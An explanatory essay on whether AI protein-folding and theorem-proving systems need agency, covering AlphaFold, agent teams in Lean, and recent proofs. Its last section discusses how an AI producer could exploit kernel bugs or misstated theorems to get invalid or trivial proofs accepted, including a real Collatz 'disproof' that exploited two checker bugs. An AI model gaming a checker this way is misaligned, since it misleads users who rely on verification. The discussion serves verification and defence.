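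AlphaFold 2, unlike h1, does not use its checker while it runs, so its success cannot depend on checking being fast or cheap. Its training did need experiments, but laboratories had already done them over several decades. At the 2009 estimate of about $70,000 per structure, 100,000 structures would have cost roughly $7 billion. Evolution had also run far more trials, and sequencing surviving organisms reveals some of the results. A direct predictor needs a large stock of already checked answers and new problems that resemble the old ones.

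### AlphaFold 3 and choosing among samples

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes from the previous system. AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment much less, and a *diffusion module* replaces the structure module. During training, a program adds random noise to the true coordinates and the network learns to recover them. The network has to learn local chemistry, such as the geometry of bonds, to remove slight noise, and the overall arrangement to remove heavy noise. To make a prediction, the system starts from random coordinates and removes the noise in steps.

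Each run still refines a single set of coordinates, without comparing alternatives. Different random starts can give different answers, and every answer has sharp local detail, even where the network's predicted positions are uncertain. As a result, AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces spurious ordered structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. To reduce this, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which shows such regions as long, loose loops, to the training data.

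Because predictions vary between runs, it also helps to run the system many times and choose the best prediction. By default, Abramson and colleagues use five random seeds with five samples each and keep the prediction with the highest ranking score, which is based mainly on the system's own confidence. For antibodies bound to their targets, they used 1,000 seeds, or 5,000 candidates, and accuracy was still improving at that number. They did not see such a large gain for other kinds of molecule.

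By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a producer that generates 5,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score is an optimizer. It is not an agent, because it follows the same fixed procedure regardless of what it observes. Antibody structures are hard to predict directly, and the designers partly compensated for this by selecting among many candidates.

AlphaFold 3 predicts static structures like those in the PDB, and running it with many seeds does not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. For example, the human protein cereblon is open on its own and closes around certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. No single set of coordinates is right for such a protein in all circumstances, so a file that places every atom accurately for one shape is still incomplete.

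### The state of the art in late 2026

Predicting the structure of single proteins is now close to solved. After CASP16 in 2024, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, judged that backbone predictions had hardly any room left to improve. Complexes of several proteins were much harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. For complexes, most groups relied mainly on AlphaFold-Multimer or its successor, AlphaFold 3.

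Biohub, the research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2 in May 2026. It builds on a *protein language model*, a network trained on billions of protein sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. Such a model can absorb evolutionary patterns into its parameters instead of reading them from an alignment. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3 on protein complexes, including antibodies, and that Biohub used it to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, wanted to know how well it does on proteins very unlike the known ones, where the first ESMFold had been weak. The size of the atlas does not show how far the learned mapping extends beyond its training data.

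ESMFold2 is open source and has open competitors among *co-folding* models, which, like AlphaFold 3, predict the structures of several molecules together. One came out in August with 717 new experimental structures of proteins bound to small molecules (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The new structures are valuable because every comparison of these models depends on past laboratory work. For instance, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares four co-folding models on 274 interfaces between proteins, 170 between antibodies and their targets, and 526 placements of small molecules.

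The results of CASP17 came out in November 2026. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* lists 269 registered groups, 74 of them automated servers. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and antibody complexes. 毛 and 杨 (2026) describe the team's system, EnsembleFold, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. According to the report, EnsembleFold gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel to produce candidates, assesses them and selects the best. Selecting among candidates makes it a clearer case of an optimizer than AlphaFold 2 was, although each engine may well be a direct predictor and nothing in the description suggests an agent.

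Where agents are used in this field, they mainly decide what to try, and a folding network still predicts the structure directly. The system in *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) uses a language model to look for better ways of preparing the alignments, and leaves the predictor unchanged. In *AgentFold* (2026), a team of agents repeatedly edits and tests the code of a small model derived from ESMFold, which mainly improved local accuracy. Anthropic's Claude has designed *binders*, new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes Claude's high success rate mostly to the use of ESMFold2 to score the designs, a choice that humans had written into the prompt.

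### Coding agents without a folding network

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) tested how well coding agents can predict protein structures themselves. It gave 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the sequences of CASP16 targets and a fixed amount of time, and asked for the position of every atom. The agents could write and run programs but could not use auxiliary neural networks such as AlphaFold. They had access to databases of sequences and structures in the open-book setting but not in the closed-book setting.

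The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. The first score is slightly below that of the ten-atom example, and the second is not far above that of a random guess. On open-book targets, the agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when the databases contained a close template, but their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's when a template search found no match. An agent can copy a template's known shape and adjust it, but without a template it has to work out the shape from the sequence, which is the mapping AlphaFold learned in training.

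The agents also lacked useful feedback. Zheng and colleagues took pairs of attempts by the same agent in the same session and checked whether physics-based scores could identify the better one. Scores from a traditional force field and from Rosetta, a long-established program for modelling proteins, both barely beat random guessing. Jumper and colleagues similarly note that physics-based prediction had proved difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, because simulating the molecules takes too much computation and accurate enough models of their physics are hard to build.

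Responding to feedback helps much less in predicting a protein structure than in writing a proof, because the only available signal is barely better for good structures than for bad ones. Inaccurate scores therefore probably explain some of the gap, though physics programs may still have helped the agents with smaller repairs, such as separating overlapping atoms.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people had totally underestimated how well coding agents can fold proteins. The open-book results support this fairly well, since the agents had to assemble a prediction method within a time limit and came close to a specialised system on some targets. The closed-book results support it much less.

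It is also unclear how much of the success comes from being an agent. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model in the test, but failed when Tu shuffled the sequences. It also succeeded on proteins that first became public in August 2026. Tu found no sign of this ability in other companies' models. The best agent in Dream-Folding-Bench could not call a protein network, but it could already do some of what such a network does. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that such models mostly draw on memory. Memory could have helped in Dream-Folding-Bench too, because CASP16 took place in 2024 and laboratories have had time to publish the structures.

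The benchmark compares a specialised network with general ones that have tools, so it does not isolate the effect of agency. To isolate it, someone would have to give the same model the same targets with and without the ability to run programs and revise its answer. An agent allowed to run AlphaFold 3 could presumably match it by submitting its output, but we would learn nothing new about how to predict a protein's structure.

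### How far a confidence score can replace the experiment

Without an experimental structure to compare against, people who use a predicted structure rely on the system's estimate of its own accuracy. For single proteins, this is usually pLDDT, a prediction of a score called LDDT. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that LDDT is based on the distances between atoms that are close together in the experimental structure. The score is the fraction of those distances that the prediction reproduces, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. AlphaFold 2 learned to estimate this score during training, when the true structures were available. A pLDDT above 90 out of 100 counts as very high confidence, and one below 50 counts as very low.

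Jumper and colleagues tested the accuracy estimate on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. That is high enough to show which predictions can be trusted, but many individual predictions are more or less accurate than estimated.

Complexes need a separate score, because a system can predict each protein correctly and still attach them to each other in the wrong place. AlphaFold's score for this is ipTM, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises the system's confidence in the arrangement of the chains. Users often read an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the complex is correct. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, October 2026) tested this reading. It measured real quality with DockQ, which compares the predicted interface between proteins with the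 experimental one, and used the standard DockQ thresholds of 0.23 for acceptable, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high quality.

The scores rank predictions well. When one antibody model reaches the high-quality threshold and another does not, the first has the higher ipTM about 93% of the time. But the scores can be badly wrong when read as probabilities. One reason is that a complex has only one ipTM, which can't equal both its chance of being acceptable and its lower chance of being excellent.

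Sagadinov and colleagues corrected the scores with *isotonic regression*, which finds the rising curve that best converts scores into observed success rates. If 45% of models with an ipTM near 0.8 pass a threshold, 0.8 becomes 0.45. The order of the models stays the same, apart from ties. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the share of models that passed. For the last two columns, they took the curve fitted to the general complexes and applied it unchanged to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database.

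| DockQ at least | Antibodies, raw | Antibodies, corrected | General complexes, raw | General complexes, corrected | AlphaFold database, raw | AlphaFold database, curve from general complexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.49 | 19.1 | 1.4 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.80 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 44.3 | 1.2 | 30.9 | 8.1 |

The correction almost removes the error when the new complexes come from the same source as the old ones, but on the AlphaFold database it made two of the three estimates worse. Sagadinov and colleagues could fix this by fitting a new curve to some of the new complexes. About 30 were enough to improve on the raw score at the two lower thresholds, and fewer were enough at the highest. Each of these complexes must have an experimental structure, so someone who moves to an unfamiliar kind of protein needs a few more experiments before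 they can trust the percentages.

Choosing the best of many models of one protein is harder than ranking models of many different proteins. The antibody test contained about 50 models for each of 1,257 targets, so a score could do well largely by separating easy targets from hard ones. CASP16 included the harder task. Fadini (2025), in *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16*, describes a challenge to pick the best five models out of thousands, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls ranking a persistent weakness of most groups. Weak ranking limits what systems like EnsembleFold can gain from generating more candidates, because a better structure helps only if it is selected.

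If a laboratory has 100 predicted complexes, each with a well-calibrated 60% chance of being acceptable, about 60 should be acceptable, but the laboratory still needs experiments to find out which ones.

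## Are the strongest theorem provers still non-agentic?

The strongest theorem provers of late 2026 are teams of language-model agents, in one case about 10,000 of them. The agents divide up the work and change course when an approach fails, though the proof they deliver is still a text that takes no action itself. Until about 2024, the strongest provers were programs that searched through possible proof steps or networks that wrote a whole proof in one go. A theorem prover can get useful feedback after every line, whereas a folding network gets almost none while it works on a protein.

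### What Lean checks

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof on the second line:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line introduces two arbitrary statements, p and q, and an assumption, h, that both are true. It ends with the conclusion that q and p are both true.

Lean treats every statement as a *type*, a category of expressions, much as "whole number" is a category that includes 7. Any expression of that type proves the statement. A proof of "p and q" is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q, so `h.1` (the first half of h) proves p and `h.2` proves q. The second line pairs them in the opposite order, so the result has type "q and p". The kernel works out this type, compares it with the conclusion and accepts the proof. If the line had used `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, Lean would have reported that `h.1` has type p instead of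 q.

More complicated statements follow the same pattern. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and a proof that a claim holds for every whole number is a function that takes a number and returns a proof of the claim for that number. Checking a long proof requires many small comparisons of types but no insight.

People usually write tactics and let Lean construct the expression:

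```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Here `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and p, and each `exact` line proves one of them. Lean can list the remaining goals after every tactic. A user can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will check the rest and warn that the proof is incomplete. One family of provers relies on the list of goals, another on the error messages and a third on `sorry`.

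### Searching step by step, or writing the proof in one pass

*Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes some early neural provers that searched a tree of proof states, one tactic at a time, and others that wrote an entire proof in one pass.

A state in the tree is a list of remaining goals. For the theorem above, the program starts from the single goal "q and p". A network suggests several tactics, Lean applies each one, and each tactic that doesn't fail leads to a new state. The program keeps expanding the most promising states until it finds one with no goals left. This is a hand-written search like the one in a chess program, so the producer is clearly an optimizer.

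The best-known prover of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its network learned to suggest tactics and to estimate how far a state is from a finished proof by attempting tens of millions of statements that a language model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations and trained on them for up to three days, so its training continued after it had started work on those problems. Like a chess program, AlphaProof is an agent in a narrow sense. It pursues a goal and responds to what Lean returns, but its only actions are Lean tactics.

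A network that writes the whole proof in one pass is the closest counterpart to AlphaFold 2. Li and colleagues report that this became the more popular approach, partly because it suits reinforcement learning and lets the user generate many attempts in parallel. Keeping whichever attempt Lean accepts is a form of selection, like choosing among AlphaFold 3's 5,000 antibody models. But Lean's kernel can reliably check whether an answer is correct, which a confidence score cannot, so one correct attempt in a thousand is enough.

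Whole-proof networks are weakest on long proofs. If a network gets each step right with 99% probability, independently of the others, a 100-step proof comes out right 37% of the time, but a 2,000-step proof only about once in 540 million attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of the best whole-proof networks of 2025, solved fewer than 50 of the roughly 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

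### Revising a proof after an error

In the same example, a network that could correct its mistakes one at a time would make about 20 mistakes in 2,000 steps and need about 20 repairs, as long as each repair worked and broke nothing else. The work would grow in proportion to the length of the proof instead of exponentially. Real errors are less independent and harder to fix, but this slower growth is the main attraction of a loop like h1's, which revises the proof in response to Lean's error messages.

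Letting a prover revise its proofs using error messages helps little on easier problems. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports one network's results on MiniF2F, a set of problems mostly at the level of school competitions. With 32 attempts per problem, the network solved 88.1% by writing whole proofs and 90.4% when it could also revise them.

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested provers on open problems in May 2026. Their strongest agent, which uses evolutionary search, solved 9 of 353 problems from Erdős's collection and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). For comparison, they built a basic agent that only alternates between writing a proof and having Lean check it. It matched the successes on the Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

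On those problems, the elaborate search saved money but wasn't necessary. But the basic agent runs the same kind of loop as h1, so Tsoukalas and colleagues compared a simple agent with a complicated one. Their result doesn't show that agency was unnecessary.

### Teams that plan and delegate

A prover can also split a hard theorem into smaller ones. It writes an outline in which each intermediate result, or *lemma*, has the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and then tries to prove each lemma. Li and colleagues explain that systems such as Hilbert and LEAP prove the lemmas in parallel and split any lemma they fail to prove.

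But a lemma can resist for several reasons. The prover may lack a hint, the lemma may be false, or the whole outline may lead nowhere, in which case further splitting only wastes the budget. Maestro, which Li and colleagues built with researchers from Amazon's cloud division and two universities, deals with this by having its agents report why they failed. It has four kinds of worker:

- Provers try to prove single lemmas. When one fails, it reports what it tried, what it lacked and, if it thinks the lemma is false, a counterexample that it has checked in Lean.
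- Planners split a lemma that the provers could not prove. A separate judge rejects the split if one of the new lemmas is as hard as the original.
- Explorers look for a different approach to the whole theorem.
- Implementers write code, for tasks in which the system must produce a program and prove that it works.

A single coordinator reads all the reports and edits the outline. If two branches lack the same fact, it can add the fact once for both. It can also drop a false lemma, abandon a branch while keeping the lemmas already proved there, or give a slow prover more time. It handles each report as it arrives, so it can redirect one worker without waiting for the others to finish.

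The older systems followed a fixed rule of splitting any lemma that failed. Maestro replaces this rule with a reasoner, because the best response to a failure depends on what has happened elsewhere in the proof.

Maestro solved 669 of the 672 problems now in PutnamBench. Li and colleagues give 597 as the best earlier published result, from Goedel-Architect. On the June 2026 release of arXivLean, a benchmark of research-level theorems, Maestro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found its own proofs of 34 of the 48 theorems, compared with 19 for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent. Li and colleagues tested four models, and the best result from a plain coding agent with any of them was 25.

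Coordination therefore helped a lot on research mathematics, more than switching the plain agent to its best model did. On some easier benchmarks it could add little, because the plain agents already solved nearly everything. Claude Code is itself an agent that can run Lean and revise its work, so the 15 extra theorems measure the benefit of Maestro's organisation over a single agent's, not how a non-agent would have done.

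### The zeros of the zeta function

The most famous results of 2026 also came from agents, though people's roles in them differed greatly. Two of these results concern the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) encode how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros.

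Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

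Claude's argument combines results from several earlier papers. It defines a space of functions in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line contribute negative ones, and bounds both together with a single inequality. Subagents reviewed the proof, looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 downloaded papers for an earlier version of it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the argument, while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean.

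Nobody gave Claude a plan or strategy, so this is strong evidence that a team of agents can do original mathematics with very little direction. Experts still examined the paper closely, so it is not evidence that the work no longer needed human checking. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no path from such methods to the full hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not have proved it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros do not change the percentage.

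### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's agents proved in September that the flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

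About 100 agents first worked for 50 hours on the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. They had a proof after 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean. If every agent worked throughout, the search took 880,000 hours of agent time, or about a century. The agents exchanged almost five million messages, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. According to *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), groups of agents explored different variants of the problem, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, merged what they had learned.

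The agents built on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines infinitely many well-behaved flows, in layers, into one that blows up. In the original version the layers needed a force that was not smooth, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working along similar lines, partly with OpenAI's own models. Buckmaster questioned whether their private sessions had informed OpenAI's work. Bubeck denied this in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, though OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of the pair's progress prompted its attempt. The dispute affects how much of the idea we can credit to the agents, but nobody disputes that a huge team of them completed the proof.

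### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's first-hand account at length. Alpöge had found two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

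He gives an example involving a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, which was proved long ago. The Soviet mathematician Stepanov's method for proving it uses functions that vanish to a high order at chosen points. This has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because it would amount to differentiating them. Alpöge and Claude decided to imitate the method by repeating an operation called a theta lift, which carries highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, Claude suggested repeating it about √X times, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this one-line suggestion would astonish mathematicians.

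The statement also contains a rough timeline that Claude compiled from the records. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reproduces it in Chinese. Its 20 entries run from October 6 to November 16. Eleven are from October, eight are dated November 15, and the last is the proof itself. One of the November 15 entries records a calculation that the argument as it stood would stop at 2/3, short of its goal, and lists possible ways around the obstacle. The burst of progress at the end fits Alpöge's description of Claude pulling ahead, though the dates alone don't establish who had which idea.

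Less is public about this system than about the other two. 听雨 reports that Alpöge usually chooses a problem and a direction, sets batches of internal Claude agents to work on it, shows any progress to a few outside experts and feeds their comments back. He may have worked differently on the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof is too long for a person to have typed, and the account describes a long collaboration in which the approach kept changing as attempts failed. So the proof was produced by an agentic system that included an expert mathematician.

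Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that Alpöge guided Claude extensively and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The statement supports the first claim, because Alpöge supplied the starting ideas and had prepared for this problem since he was a student. The second claim is harder to establish, because one successful collaboration doesn't show what Claude would have done without him. Alpöge also admits that he has not mastered all the mathematics in the proof, which is why he released only the code.

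### Did the provers need to be agents?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the result based on checks that volunteers ran on an "inert export", a static file of bare proof terms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules in the source code, and one independent checker accepted the full export in under 28 minutes.

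A non-agentic system could in principle write the same proof as an agentic one, but so could random typing. The useful question is how much more computation a non-agentic prover would need, which depends heavily on the length and difficulty of the proof.

An AI system does not need agency, in the sense of acting on the outside world, to write proofs of a few pages. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language without the internet, Lean or any other tool. It reasoned at length before answering, and a model that does this can try an approach in writing, notice a mistake and start again. Taking away its tools therefore removes outside feedback but not necessarily search.

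An AI can also get by with less agency when people supply the missing steps. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the two mathematicians who settled Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem about matrices, credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding a promising lead. They developed, verified and wrote the proof themselves.

Writing a proof as long as Alpöge's in one pass seems hopeless. No current model could write that much in one pass, and even a model that made only one error per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of getting all 17 million lines right. But Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof massively, and a future model might write the short version in one pass. That would show that a non-agent can write the proof down once people understand it, which is much easier than discovering it.

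The speed of Lean's kernel seems to explain the success of h1 and Maestro, but it explains two of the three landmark results less well. The Navier–Stokes agents had their proof before another model formalised it, and the Lean version of the zeta bound also came after the discovery. Claude's subagents got their feedback from numerical experiments and from each other's reviews. These checks can miss errors that a kernel would catch, but they were evidently good enough to guide the search. A perfect checker makes agents more useful, but they can manage with imperfect ones that are informative and easy to run.

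None of these comparisons isolates the effect of agency on a hard open problem. They do suggest that agents are unnecessary for many competition problems, that a simple loop can match an elaborate system on some open ones, and that organised teams of agents get considerably further on research mathematics where a single agent stalls or exhausts its budget. The case that agency was practically necessary is strongest for the longest proofs, where it rests mainly on how errors accumulate over many steps.

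The Riemann hypothesis was also on Ngo's list of tasks, and he wanted to know how agentic the first AI to do each one would be. For this task the answer is "quite agentic", although a person set the direction. Barnett and Gillen would have predicted that. But Ngo also thought the task probably wouldn't require an AI that seizes resources, and he seems to have been right. Alpöge's account describes nothing like the scenario Williams recalls from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware.

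The change in what actions provers can take may matter more for safety than the proofs do. AlphaProof could only choose proof tactics, whereas the subagents behind the zeta bound could run shell commands, write programs and download papers. Their developers could have used the same tools on many problems besides mathematics.

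## Can a proof checker be fooled by the proofs it checks?

A user who receives a proof from a team of agents doesn't have to trust the agents, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. But the user does have to trust the kernel's code and understand the statement being proved. A producer like h1 keeps revising its file until a validator accepts it, and it would stop whether the proof was valid or a bug in the checker let an invalid one through. It could also stop at a valid proof of something other than what the user meant to ask.

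### Why trusting the kernel is usually enough

AI now writes formal proofs far faster than people can read them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. It also reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days and has 13 million lines. Reading that proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days.

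Nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem has a proof. The kernel checks the finished proof term, so if the language model or a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel normally rejects the proof instead of accepting a false theorem. The kernel is also small enough for experts to study closely and for other programmers to rewrite from scratch.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. Its recommended checks become stricter as trust decreases:

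- A double check mark in the editor means that the kernel has accepted the theorem, given everything the file imports. The imported files may still have gaps.
- A command that prints a theorem's axioms lists every assumption it rests on. Three standard axioms are harmless, and a `sorry` anywhere in the chain of imports appears as an extra one.
- A tool called comparator is for proofs that might be malicious. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do. It then exports the proof term, runs the kernel on it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement.

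The sandbox is necessary because Lean source code can run other programs while it compiles. A file could contain a valid proof along with code that deletes the user's documents, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof. A sound check shows that the theorem follows from its axioms and definitions, but it doesn't show what the proof's producer was aiming for or what else it did while working.

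Comparator still relies on the kernel having no bugs, which is why people write independent kernels. The Lean project hosts an "arena" to which anyone can submit one, since if two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. Using two kernels protects better against accidental mistakes than against a producer that searches for files both accept. If each kernel wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, an accidental mistake gets past both only once in a trillion. A producer that searches needs one bug in each kernel and a single file that exploits both. This is harder than fooling one kernel, but its chance of success is much higher than one in a trillion because its attempts are not random.

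### Proving the wrong theorem

In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He begins with whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, and gives this example:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Someone could try to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when the exponent n is 3 or more. But the theorem is about positive numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though a sound kernel will reject any attempted proof.

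People notice an error like this when provers fail, or when one of them proves the opposite. An error that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately introduced such an error into Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open and holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that turns negative results into zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks run by an online version of comparator, because the altered statement was true. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the wrong answer for all but one.

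Sometimes the Lean code is correct but covers less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the papers are at different stages of verification, and some results without Lean code could have issues. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

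A statement can also depend on too many definitions to judge at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Its statement takes only a few lines, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

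That is real evidence, but only against some errors. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's proof could not exist. If a definition were so broad that a family included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and might well be easier to prove. Human experts still have to read the definitions to rule this out, but they can manage 5,600 lines, unlike 13 million.

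A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the translation, so it may change the argument wherever the original doesn't work. The formal theorem stands either way, but readers who want to learn why the fluid blows up can't assume that Lean has confirmed the steps in the written proof.

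Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Therefore, no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. The result doesn't prevent a few experts from agreeing on what a particular theorem means.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

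Misstatements don't discredit the kernel, but in July 2026 the kernel itself accepted an invalid proof. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody had found an exception.

According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture on July 25. It had no gaps, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who knew about the bug could have "proved" anything. De Moura's team pushed a fix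 one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean's developers released a corrected version the same day.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. nanoda's bug had already been reported and fixed, so the latest version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the public bug report.

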